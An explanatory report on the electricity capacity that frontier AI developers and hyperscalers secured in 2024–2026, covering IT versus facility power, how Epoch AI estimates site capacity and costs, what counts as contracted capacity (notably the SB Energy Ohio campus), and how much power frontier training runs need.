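# Secured electricity capacity of frontier AI developers and hyperscalers, 2024 to 2026

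## What a gigawatt of data center capacity is

Companies train and run the largest AI models in data centers, which are groups of buildings filled with specialized chips. The biggest now need as much electricity as a city. Between 2024 and 2026, two overlapping groups of companies signed contracts for most of that electricity. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train models that are among the most capable available. Hyperscalers, here meaning Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, run very large data centers around the world. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh argued in *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026) that reliable power, transmission capacity and suitable sites have become as important to expanding AI as better models and chips.

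Announcements usually state a data center's capacity in gigawatts. The figure can refer to power for the servers alone, for all the computing equipment, or for the whole site. The whole-site figure can be almost 50% higher than the figure for the servers alone.

### Watts and watt-hours

A watt measures the rate of electricity use, and a watt-hour is the amount a one-watt device uses in an hour. A 10-watt light bulb that burns for five minutes uses about 0.8 watt-hours. According to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), the average American household uses around 29,000 watt-hours a day, or about 1,200 watts on average. Utilities bill households by the watt-hour, but data center builders measure capacity in watts because cables, transformers and generators must be able to carry the site's highest load.

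A megawatt is a million watts, enough for roughly 800 such households. A gigawatt is a thousand megawatts, about the average load of Seattle. The research institute Epoch AI calculated that load in *What you need to know about AI data centers* by dividing the city's yearly consumption, 9 million megawatt-hours, by the 8,760 hours in a year.

A data center's capacity is a maximum, so it differs slightly from a city's average load. Epoch AI estimates that the large AI sites it tracks typically use 60 to 80% of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. A one-gigawatt site would draw an average of 600 to 800 megawatts over the year, somewhat less than Seattle's average load.

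### IT power and facility power

Chillers, pumps and fans use some of the electricity that enters a site, and power equipment loses some as heat. IT power is the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware, while facility power is the capacity of the whole site. Facility power divided by IT power is the power usage effectiveness, or PUE. At a PUE of 1.2, every 1,000 megawatts of IT power requires another 200 megawatts for cooling and losses.

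One example is the Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, where Anthropic uses Amazon's chips. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) puts the site at 1,037 megawatts of IT power. Multiplying by 1.2 gives about 1,244 megawatts of facility power. Baxtel's *Amazon*, an entry in a commercial data center directory, lists a PUE of 1.14 for the first building, and at that ratio the campus would need about 1,182 megawatts. The local utility has to plan for the full facility power, but only the IT power is available to Anthropic for computing.

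Operators often quote PUE as a ratio of energy over a year. Google's data centers averaged 1.09 in 2025. Capacity depends on the ratio at peak, which is higher because cooling works hardest on hot summer days. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a peak ratio of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for everyone else unless there is evidence about the particular site. Epoch AI counts 15.7 gigawatts of IT power and 20.4 gigawatts of facility power across the 99 sites in its database, a ratio of 1.3.

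### How Epoch AI estimates capacity

Few companies publish detailed capacity figures for individual sites, so much of what outsiders know comes from Epoch AI's estimates. Its staff look for sites in news reports, company statements and satellite images. They can tell an AI data center from a warehouse in the images by its cooling units, rows of backup generators and substation.

The cooling equipment then gives a first estimate of power. Almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, which the site must be able to remove. Epoch AI counts the cooling units, measures their fans, and estimates each unit's capacity with a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It divides the total by a small allowance for heat from lighting and power supplies to get IT power, then multiplies by the peak PUE to get facility power. At a Google building in Omaha,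 seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each gave an estimate of 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The water flow stated in a permit for the building implied almost exactly the same number.

Chip counts are more reliable but harder to get. Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the server power per chip, then by 1.14 to cover computing equipment outside the AI servers. Air quality permits provide a further check. Local authorities normally require them for diesel backup generators, which pollute the air, and the applications give the number and size of the generators. Operators have often sized the backup to match the site's peak load, but at the largest AI sites they increasingly install much less, so counting generators there can underestimate capacity.

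Capacity at New Carlisle is hard to estimate because Amazon cools the buildings with outside air, so there are no large cooling units to count and Epoch AI relied on other evidence. In October 2025 the head of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, said that about 500,000 chips were running in Indiana. This was consistent with Epoch AI's estimate of 398 megawatts for the seven buildings then finished, or about 800 watts for each chip and its share of the other equipment. Epoch AI added more buildings as satellite images showed them nearing completion, and its estimate reached 910 megawatts in March 2026.

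The evidence for the last step, from 910 to 1,037 megawatts, is weaker. The increase comes from two buildings that Epoch AI counts as operational from October 19, 2026. Epoch AI estimated that date using a rule of thumb that a building starts operating five months after its roof is complete, and added four months for unfinished equipment. The latest satellite image is from June, when work around both buildings was still going on. Nobody outside has confirmed the construction schedule, so it is uncertain whether the campus had passed one gigawatt of IT power by late 2026.

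Epoch AI projects that the finished campus will have 1,925 megawatts of IT power in early 2028, based on an air quality permit filed in May 2026. The trade publication DataCenterNews reported in *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) that the campus would eventually draw 2.2 gigawatts. The two figures agree if the 2.2 gigawatts is facility power and the PUE is 1.14, as in the directory entry.

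Epoch AI says its estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For New Carlisle, that range is roughly 740 to 1,450 megawatts. The product specifications allow for larger errors, because a cooling unit's real capacity can be double or half the model's prediction, depending on how the operator runs it. In practice, the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of the reference values that Epoch AI could find. However, Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on those same values, so the test is lenient.

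Comparing several independent sources narrows the range. For OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave between 139 and 190 megawatts of facility power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Misreading a photograph can cause a large error. For Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the model's first estimate was 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size, because the analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

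Totals over many sites should be more reliable than single figures if the errors are independent, because they would partly cancel. An error in a shared assumption, such as the default PUE, would not cancel. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's installed AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%.

### What a gigawatt costs

The choice of unit affects cost figures just as much. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) gave a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, or about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. The $44 billion consisted of $30 billion for IT hardware and $14 billion for everything else, including buildings, cooling and land. Both per-gigawatt costs describe the same kind of data center. One gigawatt of server power requires about 1.14 gigawatts of IT power once other computing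 equipment is included, and nearly 1.5 gigawatts of facility power at a PUE of 1.3. Dividing $44 billion by 1.5 gives about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power.

By December 2026 Epoch AI was using a cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for construction. The drop from the earlier figure of $44 billion is almost entirely due to a change of unit, since $44 billion divided by 1.14 is a little under $39 billion.

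Other analysts estimate higher costs for a whole site. The brokerage Bernstein's October 2026 estimates range from $34.6 billion per gigawatt with OpenAI's own chip to $39.5 billion with Nvidia's Vera Rubin system, according to Eastmoney's *伯恩斯坦拆解AI基建成本* (2026). Van Nieuwerburgh estimated that a one-gigawatt campus would cost about $41 billion, about two-thirds of it for IT equipment.

| Estimate | What the gigawatt measures | Cost per gigawatt |
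|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, November 2025 | Server power | $44 billion |
| Epoch AI, December 2026 | IT power | $38 billion |
| Epoch AI, December 2026 | Facility power | About $30 billion |
| Bernstein, October 2026, in Eastmoney | Facility power | $34.6 to $39.5 billion |
| Van Nieuwerburgh, September 2026 | AI campus | About $41 billion |

Much of the gap between Epoch AI and Bernstein comes from how many servers each fits into a gigawatt. Bernstein assumes an efficient site with a PUE of 1.15, where AI server racks take 78% of the load. Epoch AI's figures imply about 68%. Per gigawatt of server power, Bernstein's estimate for Nvidia's older GB200 system is about $47 billion, close to Epoch AI's $44 billion.

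Hardware prices also affect these estimates. Bernstein cut its estimate for a single Vera Rubin rack from $9.1 million to $7.5 million, largely because it revised its assumptions about memory. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), an article on Investing.com, reports that Nvidia put the cost per gigawatt at $50 to $60 billion, while Bernstein then estimated $35 billion.

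Announced investment figures may exclude hardware entirely. The figure in the DataCenterNews headline about New Carlisle is $11 billion, while Epoch AI estimates $39.3 billion for the capacity now in place there. At Epoch AI's rates, the servers and networks alone would cost about $27 billion, so $11 billion cannot cover the whole campus.

Electricity costs much less than the equipment it powers. Eastmoney reports Bernstein's calculation that powering a gigawatt of capacity costs about $1.3 billion a year, even at a fairly high price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The data center itself costs $39.5 billion, or about $6.6 billion a year when written off over six years. A company would therefore lose far more by leaving its chips idle than it could save by waiting for cheaper power.

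### Who supplies the power and who uses it

Few companies do everything between the power plant and the AI model. A power producer owns generating plants and sells their output. A utility delivers electricity to the site over the local grid, and in some regions it also owns the plants. A site developer secures the land and the power connection, constructs the buildings and leases them to a tenant. A cloud company installs the chips and rents out computing, though it may keep some for its own models. A model developer uses that computing to train AI models and serve them to customers.

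One company can hold several of these roles. At New Carlisle, Amazon built the campus and owns the chips, Baxtel names Indiana Michigan Power as the utility, and Anthropic is the user. At Abilene, by contrast, Crusoe developed the site, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Van Nieuwerburgh describes this separation of users from owners as a way to raise more money, since it brings in infrastructure funds, banks and private lenders alongside the technology companies. The separation also makes double counting easy, because Crusoe, Oracle and OpenAI could each list the same Abilene gigawatt, and adding their lists together would count it three times.

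### Thirty gigawatts against national grids

Running all the AI chips that the major manufacturers had sold as of 2025 at once would take about 30 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI, which multiplied the chips' rated power by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking, cooling and other infrastructure. In its November 2025 newsletter, Epoch AI (2025) put 30 gigawatts at 5% of the average load on the US grid, 2.5% in China and 90% in the United Kingdom. Those shares imply an average load of about 1,200 gigawatts in China and 33 in the United Kingdom. The US share is probably nearer 6%, since Epoch AI elsewhere puts the US total at around 500 gigawatts.

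The comparison overstates the electricity consumed because it compares the chips' maximum power draw with average national loads. If the chips ran at 60 to 80% of capacity, they would draw 18 to 24 gigawatts, or about 4 to 5% of the average American load. Even 18 gigawatts would be more than half of the average British load. The United Kingdom could host a few gigawatt-scale sites, but it could not power as many AI chips as the world now has without a very large expansion of its electricity supply.

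In the United States and China, delivering enough power to a single site is a bigger obstacle than the total national supply. A grid that supplies an average of 500 gigawatts may not have a spare gigawatt at the substation where a developer wants it. Epoch AI found that companies were choosing states such as Texas, which have abundant natural gas and lighter regulation, and often building generators on site as well as connecting to the grid.

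## What counts as secured electricity

Companies call electricity "secured" at very different stages of a project. In August 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia announced that it had secured capacity at a planned campus in Pike County, Ohio. Three months later that site still had no foundations, while chips were already running at New Carlisle.

### Eight stages from announcement to running chips

| Stage | Evidence that a project has reached it | What can still fail |
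|---|---|---|
| Announced | Press release or list of planned projects | Nobody has to deliver anything |
| Site controlled | Deed, land lease or purchase option | The site may never get a customer or enough power |
| Contracted | Signed lease, compute agreement or power contract | Either side may have exit rights, or the developer may not raise the money |
| Equipment ordered | Purchase orders for turbines, generators or transformers | The buyer may run short of money, or the machines may arrive late |
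| Permitted or approved for grid connection | Decisions by regulators, utilities and grid operators | Opponents may sue, and power lines or pipelines may be missing |
| Under construction | Satellite images of foundations, shells and cooling units | The building may be late, or ready before its power supply |
| Energized | Utility records, or a tenant's first rent payment | Chips may arrive late |
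| Filled with chips | Chip counts from the owner or user | Chips may break down or sit idle |

An announcement commits a company to very little. The Japanese investment group SoftBank owns most of SB Energy, the developer of the Ohio campus. SB Energy's *Portsmouth Data Center*, a notice to a federal permitting office from around June 2026, lists a pipeline of 19 gigawatts of IT power. When the company filed to sell shares at the end of August, it had contracts for only 8.8 gigawatts.

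Companies often go through the stages out of order. *Route 23, Ohio* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) uses company filings to show that SOAR AI, a small company in Chillicothe, Ohio, sold the use of 4,096 AMD chips before its landlord had made the building available. The filings also show $80 million in fees to reserve up to 400 megawatts that the site could not yet draw. Reservations are also weaker commitments than orders. In November 2026, SoftBank took a $3.7 billion charge to withdraw from reservations for power equipment.

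Permission to build a data center and permission to connect it to the grid usually come from different bodies. SB Energy is converting a former 3M office complex in Austin, Texas, into a data center called Cosmos, with about 50 megawatts of IT power in its first phase. By August 2026 the project had all the important construction permits and work was under way, but the local utility was still upgrading the substation and transmission lines needed to connect the site to the grid.

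These details come from the registration statement that SB Energy filed with the US securities regulator before its planned share sale. Such filings are usually better evidence than statements to the press, because investors can sue over false statements in them. Haaland (2026) reports in *SEC filings show that SB Energy is constructing a data center* that the company's spokesperson repeatedly suggested to a local newspaper that the Austin site would not be a data center. But the filing calls the site a data center dozens of times and describes a 15-year lease to a SoftBank affiliate.

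Satellite images are most useful during construction. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* shows three buildings at Lake Mariner, a campus in New York State that Anthropic uses, at different points in construction in July 2026. The first looked complete, consistent with other evidence that it had started operating in May. Workers were still installing backup generators beside the second and rooftop coolers on the third. An image of a finished building cannot show whether it has electricity or chips, so evidence for the last two stages depends more on what companies and utilities disclose.

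### The Ohio campus in two units

In August 2026 OpenAI agreed to a 20-year lease of the PORTS-Pike Technology Campus, which SB Energy plans to build on and around a former uranium enrichment plant. Reports give the size of the campus as 10 or 8 gigawatts, and the size of its first phase, which Nvidia partly guarantees, as 5 or 4.25 gigawatts. The larger figures are approximately facility power, and the smaller ones are IT power.

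Nvidia (2026) announced that at least 10 gigawatts of new generation would result in 8 gigawatts of IT power. *Beyond the PORTS Fence* (Salley, 2026), citing SB Energy's filing, gives the exact IT figure as 8,024 megawatts across 17 buildings, each with its own lease. Dividing 10,000 by 8,024 gives about 1.25, which is within the usual range for the PUE of an AI data center. This is only a rough PUE because the 10 gigawatts also describes the planned power supply, and power plants normally need some spare capacity.

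The first phase consists of nine buildings with 4,248 megawatts of IT power, which would need about 5.3 gigawatts of facility power at the same ratio. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia* cites a similar figure, around 5 gigawatts, from the Wall Street Journal. The other eight buildings have 3,776 megawatts of IT power. Both groups average 472 megawatts per building, nearly half the IT power of the whole New Carlisle campus.

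The 8.8 gigawatts in SB Energy's filing is also IT power, but it covers more sites. Quartr's *SB Energy (SBE) investor relations material* (2026) breaks it down into 8.0 gigawatts in Ohio, 753 megawatts in Milam County, Texas, and 50 megawatts at Cosmos. The two Texas projects make up the 0.8 gigawatts that SB Energy had under construction, according to the filing's wording in Renaissance Capital's *SB Energy*. The first 0.8 gigawatts that OpenAI expects in Ohio in 2028 is separate capacity, which SB Energy has not begun to build.

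| Figure | What it measures | Stage in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 GW | Approximate facility power of the Ohio campus | Contracted, for the same buildings as the 8 GW |
| 8 GW | IT power of all 17 Ohio buildings | Contracted |
| About 5 GW | Approximate facility power of the first nine buildings | Contracted, for the same buildings as the 4.25 GW |
| 4.25 GW | IT power of the first nine buildings | Contracted, with a guarantee from Nvidia |
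| 8.8 GW | IT power of the Ohio and Texas projects | 8.0 GW contracted, 0.8 GW under construction |

The choice of unit does not explain every discrepancy. In January, OpenAI (2026) announced the Milam County lease as 1.2 gigawatts, 1.6 times the IT power in the filing. Even at a PUE of 1.4, the campus would need only about 1,050 megawatts of facility power. SiliconANGLE's *SoftBank's SB Energy AI infrastructure unit files to go public* (2026) gives 1.59 gigawatts for the two Texas sites together, which fits neither number. SB Energy may have changed its plans, or the figures may cover different sets of buildings.

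SB Energy also mixes the units. Its web page *Digital Infrastructure* gives the "Total Capacity" of the Ohio site as 10 gigawatts, which is facility power, and that of Milam County as about 750 megawatts, which matches the IT power in the filing.

### How far the Ohio campus has progressed

SB Energy has contracts for all 8 gigawatts in Ohio and controls at least part of the land. The Department of Energy is leasing federal land at the former enrichment plant to an affiliate of the company, though SB Energy expects to put most of the buildings on private property nearby. Satellite images from late October and early November 2026 showed cleared ground near the first two building sites, but no foundations, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

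Most of the permits are still missing. In late November, *PORTS Technology Campus* (2026), a page on the federal government's Permitting Dashboard, showed two of four federal reviews as complete, with the rest due by January 29, 2027. Those reviews cover only two buildings of 472 megawatts each, together about 12% of the leased capacity. Salley found state applications for six large buildings, but no proof that every proposed facility had final approval.

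Pike County (2026) was also still negotiating with SB Energy. Its draft terms of November 18 would exempt each of "up to seventeen" buildings from property tax for 15 years. In exchange, SB Energy would make fixed annual payments of about $5.4 million for each building it completes.

The electricity supply is the biggest uncertainty. According to OpenAI (2026), the first 800 megawatts can largely use the existing infrastructure of AEP, the local utility, while the rest needs new power plants and transmission lines. If the 800 megawatts is IT power, the remaining 7.2 gigawatts would require about 9 gigawatts of facility power. The planned gas plants total 9.2 gigawatts, so the campus could run at full load only if nearly all of them were built and working.

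SB Energy does not expect to own or operate those plants. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing* (2026) reports that a SoftBank affiliate is developing them and that SB Energy's filing described them as not yet financed, constructed or contracted. An amendment on November 19 dropped the word "contracted", which suggests the affiliate had signed at least some agreements by then. The planned owner is a joint venture between the US Department of Commerce and an entity of the Japan Bank for International Cooperation, a state-owned bank. SB Energy says it has no binding or non-binding agreement with any government body to fund, build, own or operate the plants.

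Approvals for the gas supply are also at an early stage. Ohio's siting board scheduled hearings for December 2026 and January 2027 on a 1.77-gigawatt plant at the site. A 5-gigawatt plant was still at the pre-application stage in mid-November, and no one had applied to build the pipeline. Latitude Media thinks PJM, which operates the grid in much of the eastern United States, probably could not supply the full load instead, because its capacity is already scarce.

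SB Energy also lacks most of the money it needs. It estimates that its contracted projects will require $176 billion of capital spending over roughly six years, almost all of it for data centers, and it had about $1 billion of unrestricted cash at the end of September. The data center spending comes to nearly $20 billion per gigawatt of IT power, even though customers supply their own servers. Epoch AI's estimate for construction is $12 billion per gigawatt. SB Energy hoped to raise at least $5 billion by selling shares, but The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO* reports that the sale could slip into the following year.

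OpenAI has limited its exposure to these risks. It starts paying only when finished capacity becomes available, and Cape Fear Advisors found that the leases give it termination rights tied to construction milestones. The contracts entitle OpenAI to 8 gigawatts if SB Energy and its partners deliver them. The full amount therefore counts as contracted, but it is not equivalent to 8 gigawatts at a working campus.

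### The same gigawatts on several lists

SB Energy includes the Ohio campus in its contracted portfolio. OpenAI described its lease as an agreement to secure about 8 gigawatts there, and Nvidia said it had secured the first 4.25 gigawatts. Adding the three claims would give a total of about 20 gigawatts, although the campus has only 8.

Nvidia will supply the chips but will not own the buildings or use their computing capacity. It has agreed to pay up to $105 billion if OpenAI becomes insolvent or fails to pay. According to Kanchwala, SB Energy would first have to take other steps, such as trying to find a new tenant or buyer. The guarantee is meant to help SB Energy borrow by assuring lenders that the buildings will keep their value. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* explains that the guarantee takes effect in phases as data centers enter service between 2028 and 2030,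 so it does not cover the risk that they are never finished.

The guarantee affects how secure the leases are. Nvidia has only an option to back the other eight buildings. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI must find another guarantor if Nvidia declines, and Cape Fear Advisors notes that SB Energy can terminate leases if the required financial backing is not provided on time. The second phase is therefore less certain than the first, although SB Energy counts both as contracted.

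Nvidia's estimate of its business with OpenAI also includes the Ohio capacity. Nvidia puts OpenAI's existing and planned commitments at about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia hardware, rising to about 16 if Nvidia extends the guarantee to the whole campus. The increase matches the second phase, so the 12 gigawatts almost certainly includes the first. Adding them to a list of OpenAI's leases would count the first phase twice. The owner of the gas plants could also claim 9.2 gigawatts, but that electricity would supply the same computers.

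### Generators without a site

Anthropic's purchase of gas generators is harder to classify because nobody has disclosed where the generators will go. In late September 2026, the investment bank Piper Sandler announced that it had advised OnePWR Solutions, a power supplier in San Antonio, on a $3.4 billion sale to an unnamed "frontier AI lab". *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers* (Hong, 2026) connects the sale to a November Financial Times report that identified the buyer as Anthropic.

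The Financial Times put the capacity at 1.7 gigawatts, citing one person with knowledge of the deal (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports*). Both companies declined to comment. The bank's statement confirms the price and the type of buyer, but the capacity and Anthropic's identity as the buyer depend on the newspaper's reporting.

OnePWR had ordered the generators from Caterpillar about two years earlier but needed money to complete the purchase. Anthropic first planned to buy electricity from OnePWR under a power contract, but instead took over the orders and the work needed to install the generators, which should become available over the next two years. The 1.7 gigawatts has therefore reached the equipment stage without a disclosed site or any known permit.

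The generators cost $2 billion per gigawatt, including installation. That is a small fraction of the cost of a complete data center, so buying them early is a fairly cheap way to reduce the risk of waiting for electricity. Hong quotes Anthropic's share-sale filing, which describes a similar strategy for buildings. The company secures data center capacity early because it takes longer to obtain than chips, and postpones the larger spending on chips until it knows what it needs.

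If all the generators ran at once, they could support 1.2 gigawatts of IT power at a PUE of 1.4, or 1.4 gigawatts at a PUE of 1.2. The amount would be lower at a site without a grid connection, where the operator needs spare generators to cover maintenance and breakdowns. Anthropic also needs a gas supply. It warned investors that on-site generation is feasible only in some jurisdictions and that it expects more competition there for gas and pipeline capacity.

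The purchase may not increase Anthropic's computing capacity. If the company installs the generators at a campus where it already has a lease or compute agreement, they will help deliver gigawatts already on its list.

### Counting each gigawatt once

To prevent double counting, each gigawatt in the company totals from here on counts toward the organization that uses the computing. The Ohio campus adds 8.0 gigawatts to OpenAI's contracted capacity and nothing to the totals of SB Energy or Nvidia. When a cloud company rents capacity to a model developer, as Amazon does at New Carlisle, that capacity counts toward the developer's total. A description of the cloud company's fleet may still include those gigawatts, but a combined total for the two companies includes them only once.

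Totals are in IT power wherever possible. For sites with only a facility power figure, dividing that figure by the PUE gives an estimate of IT power, using Epoch AI's default ratios if nothing better is available. Power purchase agreements, power plants and generators belong in a separate total, because they supply data centers that may already be on the list. That separate total includes Anthropic's 1.7 gigawatts of generators.

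A project counts as contracted from the first signed agreement until the site can draw power, even if construction is well advanced. Options and unsigned pipelines count only as announced. On this basis, OpenAI had about 8.8 gigawatts under contract with SB Energy in November 2026, at the Ohio campus and Milam County, and none of it was energized.

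## How much power a frontier training run needs

The largest training runs whose power needs outsiders can estimate used about 150 megawatts each, far less than the 8 gigawatts OpenAI has leased in Ohio. Two statements from Anthropic in 2026 seem to conflict on whether training will need much more power. In a post on electricity prices, Anthropic wrote that training a single frontier model "will soon require gigawatts of power". In December, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Performing 10²⁶ operations on a common type of chip would require about 45 megawatts for three months.

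### From operations to megawatts

Training a model takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications, called floating-point operations. Chip makers publish the maximum rate at which each chip can perform them, so anyone who knows the total can estimate the power:

> facility power = training operations ÷ (peak operations per second per chip × utilization × seconds) × facility watts per chip

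The terms before the last multiplication give the number of chips. Utilization is the share of peak speed that a run achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. Facility watts per chip is the IT power of one chip, including its share of server and network power, multiplied by the PUE.

Suppose a training run requires 10²⁶ operations and must finish in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, on Nvidia H100s. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), an H100 can perform at most 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. For 16-bit operations, which are more precise, the maximum is half that, about 990 trillion. At 40% utilization, each chip completes about 3.1 × 10²¹ 16-bit operations in 90 days, so the run needs roughly 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, that requires about 45 megawatts.

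That figure is IT power, because 1.4 kilowatts is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 1,453 watts of IT power per H100. A site with a PUE of 1.2 to 1.4 would need about 55 to 64 megawatts of facility power for the same run.

### What one gigawatt can train

The same formula gives the size of run that a known amount of power can support. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that a campus under construction for OpenAI will have 1,750 megawatts of IT power and 5.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2028. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, measured by peak speed on 8-bit numbers. That would be about 2.9 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt of IT power.

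At half the 8-bit speed and 40% utilization, one gigawatt of that hardware would complete roughly 9 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days. This is 90 times as many as in the first example, for about 22 times the power, because the newer chips do about four times as much computing per watt.

Hardware already in use is less efficient. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives 824 megawatts of IT power and about 1.02 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI's Texas campus in November 2026. One gigawatt of the campus's chips would complete about 3.8 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days. If OpenAI used the whole campus for a single run, it could complete 10²⁶ operations in about three days.

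### Precision, utilization and duration

| Change to the first example | IT power for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|
| No change | 45 MW |
| 8-bit numbers | 23 MW |
| 30% utilization | 61 MW |
| 30 days | 137 MW |
| 180 days | 23 MW |
| Chips at Abilene | 26 MW |
| Chips planned for New Mexico | 11 MW |

Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers may not halve the power a training run needs. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that the American electricity research institute wrote with Epoch AI, warns that lower precision could make training less effective or reduce utilization. Developers might also use the extra speed to train larger models instead of saving power.

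The number format matters even more for some newer chips. In a comment on the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov puts the 8-bit speed of Nvidia's Rubin chips at 4.4 times their 16-bit speed. If the New Mexico campus uses Rubin, a gigawatt of chips there would complete about 4 × 10²⁷ operations in 16-bit, hardly more than a gigawatt of the chips at Abilene. In 8-bit, a gigawatt of chips in New Mexico would complete about 1.8 × 10²⁸ operations, whichever chips OpenAI uses.

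A developer that is short of power can train for longer on fewer chips, and many have done so. EPRI found that frontier runs had become about 50% longer each year since 2018. By 2025 many runs lasted more than 100 days. Epoch AI expected growth in run length to slow to 10 to 20% a year because companies want to try new ideas quickly. A model that takes a year to train may be out of date before it is finished.

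### The largest known runs

EPRI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a cluster drawing 22 megawatts, and that Elon Musk's company xAI used around 150 megawatts for Grok 3 and Grok 4, both released in 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek needed only about 3 megawatts to train DeepSeek-V3, which matched or beat a Meta model trained with about ten times as much computing.

The Grok 3 estimate agrees well with the formula. EPRI puts the run at roughly 4 × 10²⁶ operations on at least 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilization, 100,000 chips would take about 117 days, which is plausible for a run at that time. Their IT power would be about 145 megawatts. EPRI's estimate of 150 megawatts is meant to include cooling, so it may be slightly low.

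*Power & grid demand*, a dashboard that uses Epoch AI's model database, lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, followed by GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. OpenAI's later GPT-5 used only about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, so newer models do not always need larger runs. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* uses the same database to track the highest power draw of any training run, which was still only "over one hundred megawatts" in August 2026.

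These records cover only runs that Epoch AI has enough information to estimate. Most developers keep the size of their training runs secret, so a larger run may already have taken place.

### How the forecasts have fared

Between 2018 and 2025, the power needed for the largest training runs grew by a factor of about 2.2 a year. The number of operations grew roughly fourfold a year, but power grew more slowly because chips became more efficient and runs longer. EPRI divides the fourfold growth by 1.4 for efficiency and 1.26 for duration, which gives growth in power by a factor of about 2.3 a year.

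In August 2025 EPRI forecast that the largest runs would need 1 to 2 gigawatts by 2028 and more than 4 gigawatts by 2030. Epoch AI's summary gives 4 to 16 gigawatts for 2030, based on growth of 2.2 to 2.9 times a year. Starting from 150 megawatts in August 2025, those rates imply a run of about 430 to 620 megawatts by December 2026, well above any publicly known run.

The forecast also assumed that training computation would keep growing four- to fivefold a year despite better algorithms. EPRI reasonably pointed out that algorithms had improved about threefold a year over the previous decade without slowing this growth. Kaplan's disclosure is evidence against the assumption, at least for one leading developer. If the record for training computation had grown 4.2-fold a year since Grok 4, it would have reached nearly 4 × 10²⁷ operations by December 2026, about 40 times the level that most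 new Claude models stayed below.

Data centers, by contrast, have grown about as fast as the forecast implied. Epoch AI found that the record for IT power at a single site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3 times a year, from 237 megawatts to about 950 in September 2026. It also found that the record for computing capacity at one site doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3 times a year. The two rates imply that computing per watt improved by roughly 40% a year, which matches EPRI's assumption for leading chips.

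EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) projects 60% more electricity demand from US data centers as a whole in 2030 than EPRI's earlier scenarios did. Companies have built sites large enough for much bigger training runs, but they appear to use most of the capacity for other work. A site can run many jobs at once or serve several users, as Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) notes.

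### Anthropic's two statements

Kaplan made his disclosure in a reply to OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed using pretraining loss to help set limits on AI development. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how well it predicts. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that some of the models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations set new performance records. Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms.

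Anthropic says it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Its cofounder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the computing behind Claude, and acknowledged that publishing the figure put the company at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic has also proposed lowering the threshold for regulating large developers from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations, which would probably cover more of its own models. The disclosure gives Anthropic a reputation for efficiency, but there is no obvious reason to doubt the figure.

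A training run of 10²⁶ operations would need only about 45 megawatts even on H100s, or 4% of the estimated IT power at New Carlisle. The gigawatts in Anthropic's other statement must therefore be for larger models or for computing outside the final run.

Nesov thinks that Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, probably exceeded 10²⁶ operations. He guesses that a pretraining run the company has delayed until January 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations. A run of that size would need about 390 megawatts for 90 days on the chips at Abilene. That would be close to the lower end of the EPRI forecast but well below a gigawatt.

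A final training run is also a small part of what a developer spends on computing. The 10²⁶-operation run in the first example, on 32,000 H100s, would use about 70 million chip-hours. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic paid just under $2 per H100-equivalent hour in 2024. At that price, the run would cost about $140 million. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The run would have been about 1.4% of that.

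The rest of a developer's computing goes to experiments, other models and serving users. Researchers test new methods on many smaller models before committing to a large run, and some large runs fail. They also use existing models to write training data for new ones, and the computing this takes may not be counted in the new model's total.

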